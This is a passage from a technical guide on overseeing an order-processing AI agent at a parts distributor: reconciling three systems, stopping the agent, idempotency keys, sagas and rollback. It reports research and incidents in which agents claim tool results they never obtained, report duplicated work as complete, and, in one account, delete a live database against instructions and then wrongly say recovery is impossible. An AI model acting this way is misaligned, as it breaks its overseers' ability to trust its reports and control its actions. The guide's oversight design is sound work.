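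The adapter should also log every call, with the identifier, the time, the exact entry and reply, and the versions of the model and interface contract. The agent should not write this log. Gurram found that agents reported tool results without having called any tool in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. In most of these cases the model had written its request and its final answer together, and the test software accepted the answer without running the request. The adapter's log would show no call. The distributor should also collect any audit records that a legacy system keeps itself. Such records helped agents in the *World of Workflows* tests.

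A call log can't show that an entry took effect. To confirm that, a separate program has to read each system of record through its own read-only account. It should not reuse the agent's notes or the adapter's stored copies, because those may contain the error it is looking for.

The stock screen can handle 600 entries an hour and the agent already uses 500, so looking up 250 reservations one by one would overload the screen. If the system can list recent reservations 50 to a page, a single enquiry covers the about 42 orders that arrive in ten minutes.

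The program should read each record again later, because the repairs in the tests by Fu and colleagues often didn't last. Shortly before the van leaves is a good time, because reservations may have lapsed and customers may have cancelled by then. Each reading also needs a date and time. In one test by Mazumder and Lia, agents had to find India's current population and received a figure from the 2011 census. The data included the year, but three of the five agents presented the figure as current.

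### A false zero at Google

Monitoring can cause a failure if another program acts on a wrong reading. This caused the Google outage that Tang and colleagues describe, which happened in December 2020. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company's own account:

1. In October, Google registered its User ID Service, which handles login credentials, with a new quota system. Parts of the old quota system stayed in place.
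2. The old parts wrongly reported that the service was using no resources.
3. A grace period delayed any effect for weeks.
4. When the grace period ended, an automated system cut the service's quota.
5. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover a reading of zero for a single service.

Google could then no longer verify that users had logged in, and the outage lasted 47 minutes. Real demand for the User ID Service was high throughout. No AI agent was involved, but a program that monitors an agent can make the same mistake.

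Suppose the monitoring program's password for the billing database expires, and the connection returns an empty list instead of an error. The program then reports that none of the last hour's 250 orders has an invoice. If it automatically adds the billing lines again, 250 customers receive a second invoice. If the program searches only for incorrect invoices, it finds none in the empty list and reports no errors for that hour, even if there were some.

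The program should therefore record "no reading" separately from zero. It can test its connection by looking up a known record each time, such as the fictitious customer from the tests before go-live. If that record is missing, something is wrong with the reading. The program should automatically do no more than raise an alarm or pause the agent, because creating or deleting records based on a bad reading could do more harm than the original fault. A grace period helps only if someone receives a warning before it ends.

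### Reconciling an hour of orders

At 15:30 the program compares the orders the agent handled between 14:00 and 15:00. The 15:00 billing import should have created their invoices, so a missing invoice is not just a normal delay. The earliest reservations lapse at 16:00, which leaves half an hour to save them.

Checking that a record exists is not enough. *RITE* (2026), a test of online-shopping agents, draws on earlier research to define silent errors such as a nearly identical item, a shifted number and an out-of-date value. The program therefore compares part numbers, quantities, prices and status, and it reads the order again in case the customer has changed it. These rows are a selection from the results:

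| Order | Order system | Stock system | Billing system | Problem | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7301 | 40 sets of brake pads, £500 | 40, confirmed | 40, £500 | none | nobody |
| 7302 | 12 wiper blades, £96 | 12, not confirmed | 12, £96 | the release did not go through | automation lead |
| 7303 | 10 air filters, part AF-210, £80 | 10 of part AF-201, confirmed | 10 of part AF-210, £80 | wrong part reserved | duty clerk |
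| 7304 | 6 batteries, £480 | two reservations of 6, one confirmed | 6, £480 | duplicate reservation | duty clerk |
| 7305 | 20 spark plugs, £100 | 20, not confirmed | no invoice | billing rejected the line | finance systems lead |
| 7306 | 8 brake discs, cancelled at 14:50 | 8, confirmed | 8, £320 | the agent used an out-of-date order | duty clerk, before the van leaves |
| 7307 | 15 drive belts, £180 | no reading | 15, £180 | unknown | automation lead, if a second reading fails |
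| none | no order | no reservation | one invoice, £75 | invoice without an order | finance systems lead |

Order 7302 has the same fault as the garage's brake pad order, but the distributor now finds it within the hour instead of two days later. The program would have missed the last row if it had only worked through the list of orders, so it has to start from each system in turn and look for matching records in the other two.

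Daily totals are a useful extra check, but they can hide errors. If the agent reserves 36 too few bulbs for one customer and 36 too many for another, the total is correct even though both orders are wrong.

Reconciliation also can't detect an error that all three systems share, such as the switch to cartons of 12, or show whether the warehouse worker put the right box on the van.

### Alarms that reach a named person

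Each type of mismatch should go to one person named in the ownership record, not to a shared mailbox. An alarm that nobody acknowledges within 15 minutes can go to that person's deputy and then to the operations manager. The program should also send a short message when it finds nothing wrong, so that someone notices if it stops running.

Several mismatches at once may have a common cause, and the distributor needs to decide how many justify pausing the agent. If 0.5% of orders go wrong for unrelated reasons, there will be about 1.25 mismatches an hour. A threshold of five in an hour would then cause a false alarm about once every 14 working days, which seems acceptable. A new fault that affected one order in 20 would cause about 12 mismatches an hour, so the next hourly comparison would almost certainly reveal it. The automatic cut-offs in the adapter can use the same count.

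These thresholds are calculated from an assumed error rate of 0.5%, which the distributor can replace with its own figure after a few weeks of live work. It should also record how often the agent reported an order as done when the systems showed otherwise. If this becomes much more common after a change of model, the automation lead should investigate, even if the total number of mismatches is still low.

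### What spot checks miss

A small firm might prefer to have a clerk check a random sample of orders. If a share *p* of orders is wrong, the chance of finding at least one wrong order in *n* random checks is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 0.5% of orders are wrong, a clerk who checks 100 orders has only about a 39% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). For a 90% chance, the clerk needs to check about 460.

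| Share of orders wrong | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 45 |
| 1% | 63% | 230 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,302 |

The formula assumes a long stream of orders. If exactly ten of a single day's 2,000 orders are wrong, about 410 checks are enough. At a minute each, that is still nearly seven hours' work.

The figure of 460 checks also depends on the clerk recognising every error. A clerk who notices only half of them needs about 920. Finding every error is also much harder than finding one. On a day with ten wrong orders, a clerk who checks 100 orders perfectly finds an average of 0.5 wrong orders, so nine or ten customers still have a problem. A program that compares all 2,000 orders would find every mismatch in the records.

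Clerks' time is better spent on errors the program can't detect. A warehouse worker could open 20 random parcels a day and compare their contents with the customers' orders. The switch to cartons affected about 40 of every 250 orders, or 16%, so checking 20 parcels would have had a 97% chance of revealing it on the first day.

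## Stopping the agent and undoing its work

If a garage orders 24 oil filters and a warehouse worker finds 24 cartons in its parcel, the duty clerk has to stop the agent, and someone then has to correct the orders it has already handled. Research on agents has paid little attention to correcting work already done. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on controlling or recovering it, and it calls rollback the rarest capability.

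Researchers have tested agents thoroughly on repeated calls, less thoroughly on undoing finished work, and hardly at all on stopping and restarting. For the last two, the distributor has to rely on experience with conventional software and on reasoning about its own systems.

### Stopping at the adapter

The clerk should stop the agent through the adapter, not by typing an instruction to the model. The adapter holds the passwords, so it can refuse every new entry at once, whatever the model does next. A stop can also be partial. Tallam lists six ways to intervene in an agent's work, including pausing it, narrowing its permissions and deferring an action. For the carton fault, the adapter could refuse only entries for small parts. If nobody knows the cause yet, it should refuse all new work except lookups and clerk-approved cancellations.

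The three legacy systems keep running after the agent stops. Suppose the clerk stops the agent at 14:20. The billing file already contains about 83 new lines, and billing will turn them into invoices at 15:00 unless finance holds the file. About 167 orders from the previous hour have invoices but unconfirmed reservations, which start to lapse at 15:20.

| Where the order stands at 14:20 | Orders | Who takes over | Deadline |
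|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | 250 more every hour | clerks, most urgent first | the day's last van |
| Reserved, with a line in the billing file | about 83 | finance, who decide whether to hold the file | 15:00 |
| Invoiced, reservation not confirmed | about 167 | two clerks | 15:20 onwards |
| Entry sent, no reply received | a few | warehouse systems lead | before anyone repeats the entry |

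If two clerks spend a minute on each unconfirmed order and start with the oldest, they finish in under an hour and a half, and no reservation lapses.

The entries without a reply need the most care, because a missing reply doesn't show that the entry failed. In Zhang's design, the software records each call before sending it. After a crash, any call without a confirmed result stays "unknown", and the software flags it for attention instead of sending it again. The adapter can follow the same rule after a stop.

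Before anyone corrects a record, the automation lead should copy the adapter's log, the agent's instructions and model version, and the affected records in all three systems. If a clerk fixes a reservation and nobody has kept the old value, it may be impossible to work out later what the agent did.

The distributor should write down in advance what has to be true before the operations manager restarts the agent:

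- someone has found the cause and corrected it
- the order that triggered the stop now goes through correctly in a replay
- every unknown call has an answer, or a named person who is looking for one
- reconciliation shows that the three systems agree on all finished orders
- the adapter has a list of the orders that clerks handled by hand, so that the agent doesn't process them again

The backlog is another reason to restart slowly. If clerks could do none of the work, a two-hour stop would leave 500 orders waiting. The stock screen takes 600 entries an hour and normal work needs 500, which leaves room for only 50 extra orders an hour. At that rate the agent would need ten working hours to catch up. After closing time it could use all 600 entries and finish in under two hours, if billing keeps importing files. Clearing the backlog at full speed during the day could start the loop in which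 reservations lapse before the agent confirms them.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a label that the caller creates once for each intended action and sends with every attempt. The receiving system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result without repeating the action. For the garage's brake pads, the adapter could use "5512-1 reserve" as the key. The stock system would then reserve 40 sets only once, however often the adapter repeated the request.

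*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much keys help agents. The study ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, posts, tickets, data and software releases. In one part, four models worked first with ordinary tools, few of which accepted keys, and then with tools that all accepted them.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with ordinary tools | Duplicates with keys available |
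|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

Better models solve only part of the problem. When the reply to an action got lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of trials, because they checked before trying again. But when the first request was still in progress, they created duplicates in 56% of trials.

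Most agents used keys without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when retrying, for example by adding "-retry1". In the trials with delayed requests, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. The adapter should therefore create the keys itself and replace any that the model supplies.

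Keys also expire in many systems. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that repeating a request after its key has expired can repeat the action. The distributor should find out how long each system stores keys and send any case older than that to a person.

### When a legacy system ignores keys

Attaching a key helps only if the receiving system checks it. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out 12 business workflows, once normally and once with the reply lost after the action had taken effect. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but recovered from the lost reply in only 46.7% of the tasks they could do normally. Simply retrying created duplicates in 53.3% of trials.

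Adding keys to every request reduced the duplicate rate only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services recognised them. Those three produced no duplicates, and three more services were safe for other reasons, such as a database rule against a second identical record. On five of the remaining six, a retry created a duplicate every time. Sah and colleagues also tested a recovery program that kept a journal of calls but couldn't look inside the services. It did little better than plain retries, with duplicates in 51.7% of trials, because the journal showed what the agent had sent but not what had arrived. The main tests used two small, old models, but using a stronger model wouldn't make a service recognise keys.

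Checking the system before trying again helps, but Li proves that it isn't always enough. Suppose the agent's reservation request times out. The request may be lost or still on its way. In both cases, the agent gets no reply and sees no reservation on the screen. To complete the order, it has to resend a lost request. It will therefore also resend one that is merely late, and the stock system will reserve 80 sets.

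Waiting solves this only if there is a known limit on how long a request can take. When Li delayed requests by 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of trials right. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour got only 84% right. With keys, and a program to attach them, 94% of trials were right, and they took an average of a minute and a half.

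The billing file has such a limit because imports happen every hour. If the agent doesn't know whether it added a line, it can wait for the next import and then check for an invoice or a rejection. For the stock screen, the warehouse systems lead may be able to find out how long an entry can stay unfinished after a session ends.

An agent can duplicate more actions when it has a misleading way to check them than when it has none. When the strongest models in Li's tests couldn't check whether an action had gone through, they usually passed the case to a human operator, and they duplicated only 13% of these actions. They duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions they could look up, because they trusted a screen that didn't yet show the first request.

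For a stock system without keys, the distributor can combine these findings in a fixed procedure:

1. Use a command that sets a total, such as "set the reservation for order 5512-1 to 40", if the screen has one. Repeating it does no harm.
2. If it doesn't, type the order identifier into a field that people can search. If the system rejects a second record with the same identifier, that is even better.
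3. After a timeout, wait until the known limit has passed and then search for the identifier.
4. If the reservation is there, continue. If it isn't, send the request again.
5. If there is no known limit, or the search fails, ask someone in the warehouse.

### Why one rollback rarely covers several systems

Undoing unfinished work is easy within a single database. The database groups changes into a transaction and hides them from other users until it commits them (makes them permanent). If something fails before the commit, the database rolls back all the changes.

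Databases can also commit together through two-phase commit. A coordinator first signals every database to prepare its changes and guarantee that it can make them permanent. If all of them do, the coordinator signals them to commit. Meanwhile, each database keeps the affected records locked, and it may get stuck if the coordinator stops responding. In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) cite this risk of blocking as a reason not to use two-phase commit for long jobs involving several agents.

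The distributor can't use it because the stock screen has no command that means "promise to reserve". Billing also imports its file only once an hour, and the warehouse wouldn't let anyone lock its brake pad records for that long. People also act on each change as soon as they see it. Once the agent has reserved 40 sets, a clerk at the counter may turn another customer away, and rolling back the database won't undo that.

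### The saga

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for long database transactions. It gives up the single rollback and lets each step take effect separately. A saga has steps *T₁* to *Tₙ*, each with a compensation, *C₁* to *Cₙ*. If every step succeeds, the system carries out:

*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

If step *Tⱼ* fails, the system compensates for the steps before it, starting with the most recent:

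*T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁*

So if the third step fails, the sequence is *T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁*. The distributor's saga could have four steps.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reserve the parts | cancel the reservation |
| 2 | add the billing line | withdraw the line, or issue a credit note if the invoice exists |
| 3 | mark the order as invoiced | remove the mark |
| 4 | release the order | take it off the picking list, if the van hasn't left |

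The reverse order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent cancelled the reservation while the release was still in place, the picking list would include parts that the stock system might already have allocated to someone else.

The formula assumes that a failed step had no effect, which may be false when the outcome is unknown. If the billing line seems to have failed but billing did receive it, cancelling only the reservation leaves the garage with an invoice for parts it won't get. The adapter first has to find out whether *Tⱼ* took effect and, if it did, carry out *Cⱼ* as well.

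Some steps have no adequate compensation. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel booking with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email. Compensation can deal with the first two but can't take back the email. A step like this is the saga's point of no return. The system can still compensate for everything until it takes that step. It can then only go forward, so the remaining steps should be ones it can safely repeat until they succeed.

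Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that no planner, however capable, can avoid the work of compensating for a step it has already taken. The distributor can reduce that work by asking its vendors for cancellation commands and by doing the irreversible steps last, which is why the release comes fourth in the table, after the mark in the order system. *Cordon* (2026) applies the same idea in software by holding back effects on outside systems until it has validated the whole transaction. Once it has released those effects, it treats them as cases for audit or compensation.

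A compensation can also fail. The agent might try to cancel a reservation after someone has already picked the parts, or the screen might time out during the cancellation. Zhu and colleagues note that the outcome of the compensation itself can then be unknown. Compensations therefore need the same keys and checks as ordinary steps, and the agent needs permission for them in advance. Tallam recommends authorising a compensation together with the action it offsets. If a cancellation still fails, the case should stay open and be assigned to a named person. There is almost no evidence on how agents handle failed compensations. Sah and colleagues list faults during compensation among the possible failures but tested only faults in the original action.

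### An order that fails at billing

Suppose the sales team wants customers to hear about their orders quickly, so the agent emails them as soon as it reserves the parts. A garage orders 40 sets of brake pads for £500.

| Time | What happens | What now exists |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The agent reserves 40 sets | a reservation until 12:05 |
| 10:06 | The agent emails the garage | a promise of delivery tomorrow |
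| 10:07 | The agent adds a line to the billing file | a line waiting for the import |
| 11:00 | Billing rejects the line because finance has closed the account | a reservation and a promise, but no invoice |

The adapter first checks the billing database. It finds no invoice and a clear rejection, so the third step had no effect and needs no compensation. If the database didn't respond, the outcome would be unknown and the adapter would have to wait.

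A clerk then phones finance, because undoing the order may be unnecessary. If the garage paid its debt this morning, finance can reopen the account and the agent can add the line again for the 12:00 import. The reservation lapses at 12:05, so the agent should handle confirmations like this one first.

If the account stays closed, the saga compensates for its completed steps in reverse order. *C₂* gives the garage a correction, because the email can't be unsent. A phone call is probably better than a second email, since the garage may already have booked a customer's car for tomorrow. *C₁* then cancels the reservation, but only if it still belongs to this order and still holds 40 sets.

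Even then, if the reservation triggered the scarce-part rule, cancelling it wouldn't restore the other customers' reservations that the rule cut. The warehouse would have to restore them, using the list of side effects that was drawn up before go-live.

Most of this trouble comes from the order of the steps. If the agent sent the email after the import, a rejected line would only require cancelling the reservation, but the garage would hear about its order up to an hour later.

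### Recovery planned by a model or by fixed rules

When an agent chooses its steps as it goes, a programmer cannot write a fixed list of compensations in advance. In SagaLLM, a model plans the job, writes the code for each step and its compensation, and makes a new plan if something goes wrong. Other agents, each with a narrow task, check the results. The system in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) instead records what the agent does and undoes it by a fixed procedure.

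Chang and Geng tested their system, SagaLLM, on planning puzzles with models from early 2025. In one puzzle, a friend called Pat is collecting wedding guests from an airport when an accident slows the traffic. Without SagaLLM, the model DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which Pat set off for the airport at 1:05 pm, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM avoids such mistakes by keeping a permanent record of completed actions outside the model. Chang and Geng describe how it handled the puzzles but give no success rates, and the tests didn't involve cancelling real bookings.

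RAC works as follows:

1. Before each tool call, it writes an entry to a log. Afterwards it marks the entry as completed or failed.
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, it tries again, with a pause between attempts.
3. If that doesn't work, it has a model suggest another tool and tries that.
4. If that fails too, it uses the log to work out which actions depended on which, and puts the dependent ones first.
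5. For each action, it finds the compensation, takes the necessary details from the logged call, and carries it out.
6. It gives the agent a report of what it has undone, so that the agent can decide what to do next. If a compensation fails, it returns an error.

RAC can find a tool's compensation in RAC's settings or in the tool's description, where a developer can note, for example, that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight". If neither contains one, RAC uses a model to find it. Most of the experiments used the model and so didn't test recovery by fixed rules alone.

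Perera and colleagues compared the two systems using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three rows below are customer-service tests, in which an agent could also succeed by declining a request and leaving nothing half done. The researchers added the last three tests to cover failures that the instructions didn't mention.

| Task | SagaLLM: success | RAC: success | SagaLLM: tokens, time | RAC: tokens, time |
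|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 97% | 97% | 80,000, 76 s | 77,000, 50 s |
| Retail | 98% | 100% | 71,000, 65 s | 66,000, 22 s |
| Telecoms | 100% | 99% | 100,000, 32 s | 176,000, 58 s |
| A machine breaks down for a while | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71,000, 532 s | 9,000, 18 s |
| A machine breaks down for good | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 80,000, 202 s | 76,000, 58 s |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95,000, 173 s | 189,000, 74 s |

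The fee depends on tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. RAC was usually faster and often cheaper, though not on the telecoms tasks. SagaLLM could also get stuck making new plans. When the researchers removed its limits on the task with the permanent breakdown, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used 5 million tokens before it stopped. An agent that did this on the distributor's stock screen would cancel real reservations.

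The comparison has weaknesses. Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and had to repair it, so they may not have tested it at its best. Each of the harder tasks had only three runs. For one dinner-planning task with the same model, the paper lists three successes out of three for RAC in one table and one out of three in another.

The flight task is the most relevant to the distributor because the agent has to cancel two finished bookings when the third fails. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the more advanced GPT-5.4, neither system did it in any run. These results are far from good enough for handling orders without supervision.

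Two details of RAC's procedure would also cause problems at the distributor. Its automatic retry is dangerous when the first call may have taken effect. In Li's tests, retries of this kind cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. In the published algorithm, one failed compensation also ends the rollback, so the steps still waiting to be compensated stay in place.

RAC also undoes everything, even when only the last step is wrong. Zhai and colleagues tested a more selective rule, which goes back only to the first step that conflicts with the user's new instructions. If a garage changes its delivery address, for example, the agent doesn't need to cancel the reservation. In 1,008 simulated runs, this rule worked about as well as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

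Some further evidence favours simple rules. Zhu and colleagues tried several recovery programs on 37 simulated cases with unknown outcomes. A program that searched many steps ahead safely completed 28, and so did three simpler ones. Language models did much worse when they had to choose the next step from the evidence alone, completing 9 of 58 cases. With a recommendation from the search program, they completed 30. The programs knew every way each service could fail, an advantage the distributor won't have.

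### A tool with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and defend it with the example of a print command. Printing can't be undone, but they argue that reporting an error each time would get in the way of normal work. They add that no compensation system can help when an action has effects that can't be offset.

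But an action may lack a compensation either because it changed nothing, like looking up free stock, or because nobody can reverse it, like emailing a customer. Under RAC's assumption, the rollback would skip the email to the garage. RAC would cancel the reservation, but its report would not mention the email, and the garage would still expect its brake pads to arrive tomorrow.

The draft reversibility labels by Waghmare and Sufi suggest how often this would happen. Of the tools they classed as either harmless or irreversible, about a quarter were irreversible. Their program treats unrecognised tools as irreversible, which is the safer assumption.

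If an action cannot be undone, a recovery system can hold it until the other steps have succeeded, or alert a person that it has already happened. The distributor's agent has about ten commands, so the three teams can write down the compensation for each, using separate entries for "none needed" and "none exists".

### Restoring old data can erase later work

Restoring a saved copy looks simpler than compensating step by step. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on files, the version-control program Git and the database SQLite. In the file tests, an agent edited a text, and in some cases another person then made a legitimate change. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit.

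| Later change by another person | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | restores the text | restores the text | restores the text |
| In a different paragraph | erases the later change | holds back | removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | erases the later change | holds back | holds back |

A colleague saved a change in Git after the agent had saved one. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

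In one SQLite test, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the new row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a perfect recovery. In another test, the database's own rollback command did nothing because the agent's tool had already committed the change.

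A conditional reversal worked better. The researchers saved the old value before the agent changed it, and restored it only if the row still contained the agent's value. This preserved any later changes people had made, whether to that row or to others.

These tests were small, with two to four versions of each text, and nobody made changes during the recovery. But the same problem can easily occur at the distributor. Suppose 100 sets of brake pads are free, the agent reserves 40, and the counter then sells 10, which leaves 50. Resetting the figure to 100 would include the ten sets already sold. Cancelling the reservation gives the correct figure, 90. A full restore of last night's stock data would lose every sale and delivery since then, so the warehouse should keep it for a disaster and never use it to correct an agent's mistake.

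### An agent's claim about whether recovery is possible

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his public posts, the agent deleted the live database even though he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

This is one user's account of one agent, but the error is easy to understand. The agent hadn't tested its claim, and whether someone can recover data depends on backups and settings that an agent may not be able to see. Even a simple case can depend on such details. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box and reopened it, the draft came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

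An agent can also report success when it has made an error. In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the trials in which they had created a duplicate. In 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain, so someone who read the report would have had no reason to check.

The distributor should therefore treat an agent's claim that data can or cannot be recovered as a guess. If data goes missing, the clerk stops all writes to that system, so that nothing overwrites what remains, and phones the team that runs it. That team tries the restore on a separate copy first. The distributor can call the recovery complete when reconciliation shows that the three systems agree and the later work is still there.

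### Recovery drills and working without the agent

A procedure that nobody has practised may fail for trivial reasons, such as an expired password or a backup that has stopped running. No published tests show how often an organisation with an integrating agent should hold drills, but every quarter and after any major change to the three systems seems reasonable. The drills can use the fictitious customer and part from the tests before go-live.

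| Drill | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The duty clerk stops the agent at a busy time, without warning | minutes until the last entry, and whether anyone knows which orders are half done |
| The adapter drops the reply to a test reservation | whether the stock system ends up with one reservation |
| Billing rejects a test order after the email has gone out | whether someone contacts the customer |
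| The warehouse blocks a cancellation | whether the case reaches a named person |
| The warehouse restores last night's stock data on a separate machine | hours needed, and which of today's records are missing |

The distributor also has to keep running while the agent is off. If a clerk needs three minutes to enter an order in all three systems, four clerks can handle only 80 of the 250 orders that arrive each hour. The operations manager should decide in advance which orders come first, such as those going out on the next van or to a garage with a car on the lift.

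The adapter can save an hourly list of open orders, with each order's stage, in a form that clerks can read without the agent. IT should keep the clerks' own logins for the stock screen active, because many companies disable unused accounts. Clerks should also enter the same order identifiers as the agent, or the reconciliation program can't match their work.

Clerks lose speed and knowledge without practice. New staff may never have entered an order by hand, and the colleague who knew that "packs" meant boxes of ten may have left. Each clerk could spend half a day a month entering ordinary orders without the agent, which would also show whether the written instructions still match the screens. If four clerks manage only 50 orders an hour, the distributor has to train more people or decide which customers can wait until the next day.
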